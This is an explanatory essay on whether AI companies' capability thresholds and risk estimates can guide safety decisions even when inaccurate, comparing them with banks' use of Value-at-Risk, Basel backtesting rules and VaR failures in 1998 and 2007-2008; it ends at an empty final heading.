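# Can capability thresholds and risk estimates guide AI safety decisions when they are known to be wrong?

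## What thresholds and risk estimates are, and what they do besides predict

AI companies use capability thresholds and risk estimates to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection, a later release or a halt to its training. A company writes down a dangerous level of ability in advance, tests new models against it, and promises to act if a model reaches it. Sixteen AI developers signed similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish such frameworks.

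The companies that rely on these tools openly acknowledge the tools' weaknesses. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy in February 2026, it wrote that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly come near a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had crossed it. It added the corresponding safeguards anyway. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its policy. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

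In both cases, an uncertain reading changed what a company did. Whether companies should act on such readings is a practical question. Acting on a wrong one wastes money and holds back useful products, but without any threshold, each decision depends on who happens to be involved when the model is ready.

### The terms

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company says it will add safeguards, delay or stop. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

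A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and size of harm that a company or regulator will accept. The standard example is from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration wants the probability of failures that would prevent a safe landing to be at most one in a billion per flight hour. The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute cite this figure in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*.

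Checking whether an activity stays within such a limit requires a risk estimate, which is a figure or graded judgment of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. It does not have to be a precise number. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which plots threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood against impact.

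An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. One example is ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on it. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a model, such as misuse filters, security against theft, and monitoring. Anthropic, for instance, runs classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers and block content that could help someone build a weapon.

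A safety framework is a company's published policy linking thresholds to safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development as well if it reaches Critical. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model that reached Critical until it had specified those safeguards. Some other frameworks are looser. The evaluation group METR compared twelve frameworks in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

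Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a named action if a named condition holds. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) works through the example of a model that could advise a malicious amateur well enough to give them a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Under the commitment, the developer may offer such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. Until the developer can meet those conditions, it should neither release nor keep the model.

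### Limits on risk and limits on capability

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) gave the fullest early case for stating limits as risk rather than capability. They argued that risk thresholds are more principled but harder to apply. People want to avoid harm, and a capability matters only so far as it makes harm more likely or worse. But risk is harder to measure, because a company can already test a capability, whereas the probability that somebody will use it to cause a disaster depends on attackers, defenders and luck.

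Koessler and colleagues distinguished two ways of using a risk threshold. A company can use it directly by estimating the risk from a model, comparing the estimate with the limit, and deciding on that basis whether to release the model. Or it can use the threshold indirectly, to help work out how capable a model would have to be before the risk became unacceptable. The company then sets its capability threshold at that level and bases later decisions mainly on evaluations. They recommended the indirect use for the time being, with a more direct role if estimates became reliable. One of their worries was that direct use gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, because it calculates the number that it must keep below the limit.

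Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show what the step from risk to capability involves. For each route by which an attacker might use a model, they calculate

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from a success. They do the sum once with AI and once without, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They then try to connect scores on capability tests to these quantities, so that a given score implies a given amount of expected harm. For cyberattacks they obtained illustrative figures. For biological weapons they judged the evidence too thin to support a number at all.

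The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, favored capability thresholds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Aviation regulators can set numerical limits on risk because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little comparable history and must expect kinds of failure that nobody has seen. The Forum was also wary of compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. These are easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. The Forum saw capability thresholds as an "effective compromise" between numerical risk limits and compute thresholds.

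At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, some participants in the OECD and AI Security Institute discussion disputed the claim that AI is too new for numerical limits, arguing that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to debate them. Others pointed out that any threshold involves a judgment about how safe is safe enough, and that a precise probability can hide that judgment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that, in practice, companies still mostly use capability thresholds to decide what risk to accept, and that these thresholds capture whether a harm is possible but often leave out the circumstances that make it likely.

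### Misses, false alarms and where they come from

A threshold can produce a miss, where it fails to flag a dangerous case, or a false alarm, where it flags a safe one. Misses are the obvious worry, but false alarms also do harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also warned customers that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. If the model had not needed those protections, the extra compute and the disruption would have been unnecessary.

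A company can move a threshold to reduce either misses or false alarms, but reducing one increases the other. Karnofsky recommends reducing misses with a buffer, meaning that the company acts when evaluations suggest a dangerous capability is near rather than clearly present. The usual tests also reduce misses and add false alarms, because they are easier than the real task. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to guide anyone through building a biological weapon, so a low score is good evidence of safety, but a high score is much weaker evidence of danger. Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biological tests, which left the company unable to argue strongly that the risk was low or that it was high.

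Misses and false alarms can come from random error, in which estimates scatter on both sides of the truth. Anterola and colleagues use a figure of about $500 billion for the world's annual losses from cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A threshold based on that figure may be too strict or too lax, and whoever sets it has no way to tell which. More data, independent estimates and a buffer all help with this kind of error.

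Steady bias is different because the error always runs in the same direction, so repeating the measurement does not reduce it. Losses reported to the FBI came to $16.6 billion in 2024, about a thirtieth of that global estimate, so a threshold based on reported losses alone would consistently understate the harm. Evaluations can also be biased in this way. Anthropic (2026) records in the public log of changes to its policy that some of its early tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the effect was small, but such omissions can only make a model look weaker than it is.

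A threshold can also be too vague for anyone to tell whether a model has crossed it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of "meaningful uplift", a phrase common in thresholds for biological weapons, which refers to a real danger but is too loose to enforce consistently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that companies often don't specify whether they mean a novice or an expert using the model, which can change the result entirely. Thresholds with numbers can be ambiguous too. Anthropic's February 2026 policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling the speed of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, a much weaker condition. The company reworded it within six weeks. Better tests don't fix this kind of vagueness, because two people with the same results can still disagree about whether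 the model has crossed the threshold.

Finally, a company may accurately measure the wrong thing. Touzet and colleagues criticize capability scores in general on this ground. They argue that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves, so a score should be one of the inputs to a risk model. A company can also choose the wrong baseline. If it compares each new model with the last generation of AI rather than with a world without AI, it may find every increase in risk acceptably small while the total risk grows. Measuring the wrong thing is probably the hardest fault to notice, because the results can be stable and precise. In May 2026, three months after rewriting its whole policy, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons so that it would correspond more closely to the threat.

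### Four jobs

People use thresholds for four purposes, and these faults affect some purposes more than others. Any of the faults would count heavily against a threshold that was only a forecast.

One use of risk estimates is to predict harm, and every kind of error matters for this use. An insurer setting a premium and a regulator checking whether a risk falls under a legal limit both need an estimate that is roughly right.

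Thresholds also trigger action. The company needs to know only which side of the threshold a model is on, and it sometimes acts on less than that, as with Astra in August 2026. The people involved don't have to agree about the future. Karnofsky presents the if-then commitment as a bargain between those who expect a dangerous capability soon and those who doubt it will ever arrive. The first group expects real protection from the commitment, and the second expects it to require little more than some testing. The commitment also gives engineers a list of protections to build and a reason to start early.

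A threshold can also constrain the company that sets it. A company that writes its rule before the model exists does not yet know which product the rule will delay or what its rivals will have released by then. The Frontier Model Forum warns that without thresholds fixed in advance, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc. The first version of Anthropic's policy went furthest in constraining the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Even a crude threshold may bind a company quite well if outsiders can see when a model has crossed it. Vague wording weakens the constraint because the company that wants to release the model also interprets the rule.

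The remaining job is to give several parties a shared reference point, which can be useful even if it is inaccurate. At present the companies' thresholds hardly match. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold, Google DeepMind's had one based on additional expected harm, and OpenAI's had two based on what the model can do. The same model could cross OpenAI's lower threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Where outsiders cannot compare or audit the thresholds, a company can weaken its own while claiming to keep commitments like everyone else's, and its rivals then come under pressure to follow. A shared threshold could relieve some of that pressure even if it were inaccurate. If every company used the same test and its scores were 20% too low, outsiders could still see which models were over the threshold. Formal models of commitment and coordination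 make this reasoning more exact.

### A tenfold error

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between predicting harm and triggering a response. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose a model enables an attack that would do $200 billion in damage, attackers make ten serious attempts a year, and a company estimates that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. By the formula above, the expected harm is 10 × 0.001 × $200 billion, or $2 billion a year. Suppose also that a set of safeguards would prevent half of that harm.

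The company's estimate may be ten times too high or ten times too low:

| True chance of success per attempt | Expected harm a year | Harm prevented a year | Worth paying $50 million a year? | Worth paying $500 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 (the estimate) | $2 billion | $1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $200 million | $100 million | Yes | No |

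The estimate is useless as a prediction. A regulator with a limit of $1 billion a year would find the model in breach at the estimated risk, but comfortably within the limit if the true risk were ten times lower. The same estimate still works as a trigger for the $50 million safeguards, where it leads to the right decision in every row. Those safeguards pay for themselves whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 20,000. The estimate is twenty times higher, so a tenfold error would not change the right decision. If the safeguards cost $500 million, the break-even chance rises to 1 in 2,000. The estimate is only twice that, so a tenfold overestimate would lead the company to spend $500 million to prevent $100 million of harm.

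The accuracy a trigger needs depends on how much the response costs. Anthropic reported that it could apply its existing safeguards on its own at reasonable cost, but warned that this might not hold at higher capability levels. Stopping development, which OpenAI promised to do at the Critical level, costs far more than running a filter, so a rough estimate is a much weaker guide to that decision. The calculation also assumes that the error is no more than tenfold and that the safeguards work against the attack that occurs, and a company that has measured the wrong thing can't rely on either assumption.

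Banks have faced the same problem for decades. In the 1990s they adopted Value-at-Risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely, and they and their regulators kept using it after it failed in 2008. Because trading losses occur daily and are measured in money, outsiders could count how often the estimate was wrong and see what banks did with it anyway. Nobody can yet do this for catastrophic harm from AI.

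## How banks and regulators adopted Value-at-Risk

Every Value-at-Risk (VaR) figure has a stated probability and period. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100. VaR doesn't measure how much more, so two portfolios can have the same VaR even if one would lose $12 million on its bad day and the other $200 million.

Large US banks developed Value-at-Risk for their own use in the 1980s. By the late 1990s regulators were using it to set how much capital banks must hold, meaning the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses. Regulators knew the figures could be badly wrong and designed the 1996 rules to allow for this.

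### Calculating VaR

The simplest method, called parametric, summarizes a portfolio's returns with a few parameters. Take a $100 million portfolio whose daily returns average about zero and have a standard deviation of 1%, or $1 million. If the returns follow a normal distribution, the loss exceeds 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days. The one-day 99% VaR is therefore

2.33 × 1% × $100 million = $2.33 million

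At the 95% level, the factor is 1.65 and the VaR is $1.65 million. Banks often convert a one-day VaR to a ten-day VaR by multiplying it by the square root of ten, which gives a ten-day 99% VaR of about $7.4 million. This is valid only if each day's price movements are independent of the last.

A bank with many holdings also needs to know how they move together. Suppose a second trading desk has the same one-day VaR of $2.33 million. The two desks' combined VaR is $4.66 million if their returns are perfectly correlated, but $3.3 million if they are uncorrelated, because their bad days then rarely coincide. A wrong correlation can therefore produce a poor VaR even when the bank measures every volatility correctly.

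Historical simulation does not assume that returns follow a normal distribution. The bank calculates what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each of, for example, the last 500 trading days, and ranks the results. The 99% VaR is roughly the fifth-largest loss. This captures any extreme movements in those 500 days, but the estimate depends on a handful of observations, and a calm period produces a low VaR even if the market has become fragile. A third method, Monte Carlo simulation, uses randomly generated market movements instead of historical ones. It suits options, whose value can change out of proportion to the price of the underlying asset, but the bank has to choose the distribution that generates the scenarios.

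The RiskMetrics Group's *Risk Management* (1999), a guide from a company that grew out of JPMorgan's risk research, notes that all three methods assume past returns indicate future risk. They are therefore vulnerable to a sudden change in how markets behave. The guide also warns that VaR models tend to lose accuracy above the 95% confidence level.

JPMorgan calculated its internal daily VaR at 95% confidence. At that level, a loss exceeds VaR about once a month, which is often enough for traders to compare the figure with their own results. At 99.9%, a loss would exceed VaR only about once in four years, so the figure would look more cautious but almost nobody could check it. Dennis Weatherstone, a former chief executive of the bank, reputedly said that VaR got him to 95% confidence and that he paid his risk managers to look after the rest.

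### From internal report to capital rule

Regulators used something like VaR before most banks did. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) describes a 1980 rule in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission required securities firms to hold enough capital to cover, with 95% confidence, the losses they might suffer in the 30 days it would take to liquidate them. The firms soon began adapting this calculation for their own purposes.

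Banks needed VaR because trading had become harder to supervise. Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, let a single trader take on large risks with a phone call, and two contracts with the same face value could carry very different risks. Each desk measured these risks in its own way. As Holton points out, nobody can add an oil desk's sensitivity to the price of crude to a currency desk's sensitivity to the yen. VaR expresses both as a possible loss in dollars at the same probability.

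Every afternoon, JPMorgan recorded its trading positions around the world and estimated the loss it had a 5% chance of exceeding over the next 24 hours, known as its Value-at-Risk (VaR). In October 1994 it released RiskMetrics, which gave other firms its method and the market data they needed to apply it. In a survey that year for the Group of Thirty, an association of bankers and officials, 43% of derivatives dealers were already using some form of VaR and another 37% planned to by the end of 1995.

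The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the major industrial countries, made VaR part of regulation. Its 1988 agreement on bank capital covered losses from borrowers who fail to repay, but not trading losses. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard method for trading risk, in which supervisors would fix percentages for each type of holding. Banks asked to use their own models instead. The Basel Committee's *Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) allowed this as an alternative to the standard method if a bank's supervisor approved the model and the bank met conditions on matters such as stress testing and internal oversight. A bank that chose its own model could not normally go back to the standard method. The US rule, published in the Federal Register (1996), required every bank with significant market risk to use its own VaR model from January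 1998.

Under the amendment, a bank calculated a ten-day 99% VaR every day from at least a year of data. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) defines the capital charge as the larger of two amounts:

- the previous day's VaR
- three times the average VaR over the last 60 business days

For the $100 million portfolio, with a steady ten-day VaR of $7.4 million, the charge is about $22 million.

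Many banks thought the multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to do without one. The Basel Committee responded by listing the models' faults. Extreme price movements are more common than the normal distribution implies, and volatilities and correlations can change abruptly. Models generally ignore trading within the day, cannot adequately capture exceptional events, and often value options by simplified methods. The multiplier was meant to allow for these errors and for losses that build up over longer periods. The Committee judged three to be reasonable but offered no calculation deriving it from these faults.

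With that margin, a bank whose model showed only a third of its true VaR would still hold capital equal to the true figure, but banks with good models held more than they needed. Even so, the Basel Committee (1996) reported, from the portfolios of several major banks, that internal models would generally produce a lower capital charge than the standard method. The Committee approved, because the models took account of diversification and the saving encouraged banks to develop them. But the saving also gave banks a reason to adopt VaR whether or not it was accurate.

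### The backtest

A fixed multiplier does not stop a bank from understating its risk, because tripling a low estimate still gives a low figure. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) therefore made the multiplier depend on how accurate the model's past estimates had been.

Every quarter, the bank compares its one-day 99% VaR for each of the last 250 trading days with what it gained or lost. A day on which the loss exceeded VaR counts as an exception, and an accurate model should have 2.5 of them on average. The test uses one-day figures, although the capital charge uses ten-day ones, because a trading portfolio changes too much in ten days for a fair comparison. The number of exceptions puts the bank in one of three zones:

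| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has this many exceptions or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 89.22% (for four) |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | 95.88% |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | 98.63% |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | 99.60% |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | 99.89% |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | 99.97% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 99.99% (for ten) |

The Committee rejected a single pass mark because none would have worked well. If supervisors failed every model with five or more exceptions, they would fail 10.8% of accurate models and pass 12.8% of models whose VaR covered only 97% of days. If they failed only models with ten or more, nearly all accurate models would pass, but so would 77.9% of models with 97% coverage. With normally distributed returns, a bank whose VaR covers 97% of days instead of 99% has understated it by about a fifth.

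The zones let supervisors respond more strongly as the evidence against a model grew. In the yellow zone, supervisors would normally raise the multiplier unless the bank could show that its model was sound, for example by tracing the exceptions to unexpected market volatility. This put the burden of proof on the bank, which knew far more about the model than its supervisor did. In the red zone, the increase was meant to be automatic, and the bank had to start improving its model immediately. The Committee allowed leniency after a sudden change in market behavior, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

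The increases in the multiplier were roughly large enough to cancel what a bank saved by understating its risk. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's VaR covers only 98% of days. If returns are normally distributed, the bank would have to multiply its VaR by about 1.14 to cover 99%, and 3 × 1.14 is close to the 3.40 in the table. A bank that reported three-quarters of its true VaR could expect about ten exceptions a year and a multiplier of 4. Since 4 × 0.75 = 3, it would hold the same capital as if it had reported its true VaR. A bank that reported half could expect about 30 exceptions, but because the multiplier was capped at 4, its capital would be a third lower than it should be. For errors that large, the main deterrent was the supervisor's power to stop the bank using the model. A bank can also lower its VaR by changing the model, as JPMorgan did in 2012.

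The Basel Committee accepted that counting exceptions could not reliably separate good models from bad ones. It still thought a clear but imperfect framework was "preferable to a purely judgmental standard". The zones have lasted well beyond the 1990s. SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, part of the Saudi central bank's rulebook, repeats the Committee's reasoning almost word for word.

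### Jorion and Taleb

In 1997, as banks were preparing for the new rules, Philippe Jorion and Nassim Taleb argued over whether anyone should use VaR. Taleb, an options trader, had attacked it in a magazine interview. Jorion, a finance professor who had written one of the main books on VaR, published a criticism of the interview, and Taleb replied.

In *Risk2*, Jorion (1996) examined the sampling error in VaR figures and still called the measure indispensable. A risk manager can allow for an error of known size. Jorion also argued that daily volatility can be estimated much more precisely than the average daily return. For the $100 million portfolio, with 250 days of independent, normally distributed returns, the standard error of the estimated volatility is about 4.5% of its value, so a VaR of $2.33 million has a standard error of about $100,000. If the portfolio earns 8% a year, its average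 daily return is about 0.03%, with a standard error about twice as large.

Jorion thought VaR would also have given warning of disasters such as the 1994 bankruptcy of Orange County, California, which had borrowed heavily to bet on interest rates. He wanted banks to supplement VaR with other methods rather than give it up because of its gaps.

Taleb (1997), in *Against Value-at-Risk*, challenged the assumptions behind this apparent precision. The standard error of $100,000 is right only if volatility is stable and extreme movements are as rare as the normal distribution implies. Taleb had seen markets move by 7 to 30 standard deviations, as estimated from what traders knew beforehand. Under a normal distribution, a daily loss of seven standard deviations should happen about once in 800 billion days, so if one occurs, it is much more likely that the model is wrong.

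Taleb argued that adding past crises to the data would not solve this, because people adapt to the last crisis and the next one takes a different form. Bonds rose sharply when stocks crashed in 1987. Taleb and other traders counted on bonds doing so again in the smaller crash of 1989, and they lost money.

Taleb also argued that bankers would treat VaR as an "alibi", evidence of diligence that they could show to shareholders and taxpayers after losing money on risks they had not understood. He thought it would also encourage untrained people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. He wanted risk managers to list possible crises and the loss in each, without assigning probabilities. In his view, anyone who could do simple arithmetic could have seen that Orange County had borrowed too much.

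Taleb was largely right about extreme losses, and the Basel Committee admitted much of this in its own list of faults. But the Committee needed a figure that supervisors could check against results and multiply by a safety factor, not a prediction of a seven-standard-deviation loss. Supervisors can check a 99% VaR within a year, but nobody can backtest a list of crises that has no probabilities attached. If a bank suffers a loss that was not on its list, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was careless or unlucky. A good list may do more than VaR to prevent a bank from failing, but it is harder for a regulator to enforce. The alibi argument is more difficult to answer, because even an accurate VaR could make bankers complacent.

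### How accurate the banks' figures were

Neither Jorion nor Taleb could cite a systematic study of the figures that banks produced, because the banks kept them confidential. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001; final version 2002) provided the first direct evidence. O'Brien worked at the Federal Reserve, and he and Berkowitz obtained daily VaR figures and trading results from six large US banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. To hide the banks' identities, they divided each bank's figures by the standard deviation of its daily results.

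The table shows their findings. The second column, calculated from their averages, compares each bank's typical VaR with the loss it actually exceeded on 1% of days. A perfectly calibrated model would score about 1.

| Bank | Average VaR ÷ actual 99% loss | Exceptions (days in sample) | Exceptions in August to October 1998 | Average loss beyond VaR, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 3 (569) | 3 | 2.1 |
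| 2 | 0.8 | 6 (581) | 5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3 (585) | 3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0 (573) | 0 | None |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1 (746) | 1 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3 (586) | 2 | 5.8 |

The banks' VaR figures were too high in ordinary conditions and too low in the one crisis of the period. With accurate models, losses would have exceeded VaR about 36 times across the banks, but they did so only 16 times. Fourteen of those fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. Losses exceeded VaR on 3.6% of days in those three months, and on only two of the other 3,250 or so days in the sample.

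The backtest would have missed most of this. On the Basel count, only Bank 2 had enough exceptions to leave the green zone. Bank 6 would have stayed in that zone despite three losses that averaged almost six standard deviations beyond VaR, because the count doesn't reflect the size of a loss. The Basel Committee had told supervisors to consider size but set no penalty based on it. The Committee also calculated its error probabilities on the assumption that exceptions occur independently, but in 1998 they came in clusters.

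Berkowitz and O'Brien then compared the banks' models with a much simpler GARCH model, which forecasts volatility from recent results and raises its forecast after large gains or losses. Their model used only each bank's total daily profit or loss, whereas the banks' own models tracked tens of thousands of positions. The simple model still did at least as well. Losses exceeded its VaR on about 1% of days, and its average VaR was lower at five of the six banks, yet its largest misses were no worse overall. In late 1998 it raised its VaR by between 80% and 250% for four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own figures moved by between −20% and +30%. However, some of the GARCH model's exceptions were clustered too.

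Some of the banks' excess caution came from how they did the calculation. They left fee income out of VaR but counted it in their trading results, which made losses look rarer. Several added up the VaRs of separate desks as if every desk would have its bad day at once, which in the earlier two-desk example would turn $3.3 million into $4.66 million. Regulation also contributed, because banks that calculated VaR desk by desk had to add the figures this way, and the requirement to use at least a year of data slowed their response to market changes. The backtest also penalized banks only for figures that were too low. Manganelli (2001), an economist at the European Central Bank, answered the title question of *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* with "very inaccurate!" and added the one-sided penalty to the list of problems.

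A more responsive VaR would not necessarily make a better capital rule. In a 2002 article on whether the capital charges had destabilized markets in 1998, Jorion argued that capital requirements should be reasonably smooth over time as well as accurate. If a bank's VaR triples in a crisis, the bank must raise capital or sell assets just when both are most difficult.

The capital rule also left a wide margin for error, because it multiplied VaR by three. The averages that Berkowitz and O'Brien published allow a rough check, if each bank's ten-day VaR was its one-day figure times the square root of ten. On that assumption, five of the six banks lost no more than about a third of their basic capital charge on the worst single day of the 1998 crisis, so they had ample cover even though VaR was inaccurate. Bank 6, whose backtest would have raised no concern, lost roughly the whole charge. Losses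 over several days would have used up more of the charge, and six banks in one crisis are a small sample. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, later found the same combination of caution in normal times and clustered exceptions in the 2008 financial crisis.

### Why inaccurate models spread

The sociologists Yuval Millo and Donald MacKenzie (2009) argued in *The usefulness of inaccurate models* that financial models can succeed without being accurate. They attributed the success of modern risk management mainly to its usefulness for communication and organization. They drew on interviews and documents about the American options markets from the late 1960s to the early 1990s. The models they studied descended from the Black-Scholes-Merton formula, which gives a theoretical price for an option.

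At first, individual traders used the formula to find prices. Over time it became part of how the market operated, including how it calculated the money traders had to deposit against possible losses. *Building a Boundary Object* (Millo and Mackenzie, 2007), an earlier version of the research, describes three groups that each meant something different by risk. Traders worried about prices moving against them. The securities regulator worried that customers would lose money through their brokers' positions, and the clearinghouse, which guarantees trades, worried that traders would fail to pay. All three could use the same calculations without agreeing on what risk was.

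Millo and MacKenzie call such a thing a boundary object, a term from the sociology of science for something that several groups can use in their own ways and still recognize as the same thing. They argue that as more of the market's routines came to depend on the models, the accuracy of the predictions mattered less. The main test was the stock market crash of October 1987. They conclude that the model was inaccurate when people most needed it, but that its practical usefulness outweighed the failure.

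Their history ends before JPMorgan released RiskMetrics and concerns option pricing, so it is not direct evidence about VaR, but parts of it fit VaR well. Banks wanted a single measure because their desks could not compare risks, and the RiskMetrics Group promoted VaR as a "common language" within a firm and with regulators, rating agencies and shareholders. A bank whose VaR was three times too high, like Bank 4, could still use it to compare desks if the error was similar across them.

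VaR also spread for reasons other than communication. Internal models usually reduced a bank's capital charge, and large trading banks in the United States had to use them. From the start, regulators also required a test of VaR's accuracy, though a weak one, which suggests that they cared about more than a shared vocabulary. A model can also be useful to everyone who works with it while exposing them all to the same mistake. Taleb made this complaint in 1997, arguing that VaR's popularity was not evidence in its favor because bank managers were comfortable making the same blunders as their competitors.

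## Value-at-Risk in the crisis of 2007 and 2008, and why it was kept

A bank with an accurate 99% VaR should have two or three exceptions a year. UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, had 29 in 2007 and 50 in 2008, according to its *Registration Document*, which contains its 2008 annual report. The exceptions began in the third quarter of 2007, as securities backed by American subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit) lost much of their value. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007), a report on the trade site Risk.net, gave the quarter's figures for several banks. The last column of the table shows roughly how many exceptions an accurate model would have produced.

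| Bank | Period | VaR level | Exceptions | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | Third quarter 2007 | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
| UBS | All of 2007 | 99% | 29 | 2.5 |
| UBS | All of 2008 | 99% | 50 | 2.5 |
| Credit Suisse | Third quarter 2007 | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | Third quarter 2007 | 95% | 10 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | Third quarter 2007 | 95% | 5 | 3 |
| Lehman Brothers | Third quarter 2007 | 95% | 3 | 3 |

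Before the crisis, Value-at-Risk figures had mostly been too high. UBS had not had an exception (a day when losses exceeded the figure) since 1998, while an accurate model would have produced about 20. In the first half of 2007, Bear Stearns and Goldman had one each and Lehman had none, when the expected number was six each. Berkowitz and O'Brien had found the same combination in 1998.

If returns are normally distributed, 50 exceptions in a year mean UBS's VaR was just over a third of what it should have been. UBS had made the test easier by taking its hardest-to-sell mortgage positions out of VaR in January 2008. The Basel multiplier stopped rising at ten exceptions, so UBS's 50 exceptions raised its capital charge no more than ten would have.

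Lehman had exactly as many exceptions as a good model would produce, yet it went bankrupt a year later. Counting exceptions can show that a model is wrong, but it is a poor way to predict which bank will fail.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 Goldman announced that one of its hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that Goldman had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often such losses should occur if returns follow a normal distribution.

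| Loss, in standard deviations | Expected frequency |
|---|---|
| 3 | Once in 3 years |
| 5 | Once in 14,000 years |
| 10 | Once in 5 × 10²⁰ years |
| 25 | Once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

The universe is about 14 billion years old. The economist John Kay concluded that no 25-standard-deviation event had occurred and that Goldman's models had failed to describe the market.

Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a belief, makes the argument exact. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a book by Taleb, applies it to Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, whose partners blamed a ten-standard-deviation event. Suppose somebody is 99.9999% sure that returns are normal and gives the remaining one-in-a-million chance to a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with fatter tails. A ten-standard-deviation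 loss has a daily probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ under the normal distribution and about 7 × 10⁻⁵ under the t distribution. After one such loss, the odds are trillions to one against the normal distribution.

Under the same Student's t distribution, a 25-standard-deviation loss should happen about once in 2,000 years, which is rare but plausible. Dowd and colleagues thought fat tails did not matter, because the probability could be 10¹⁰⁰ times higher than under a normal distribution and still be negligible, but the t distribution raises it by much more than that. Several such losses in a row would still be close to impossible if the days were independent, so the volatility estimate was probably out of date as well. If true volatility had risen to five times the estimate, each of Viniar's moves was really a five-standard-deviation move, which this distribution produces about once in four years.

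Goldman had a similar surprise in January 2015, when the Swiss central bank stopped holding down the value of the franc. Kay noted the following month that Viniar's successor had called the result a "20-plus standard deviation" event. The central bank's policy had kept the franc almost steady against the euro for years, so the franc's past volatility did not show how far it could move once the policy ended.

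### What the models left out

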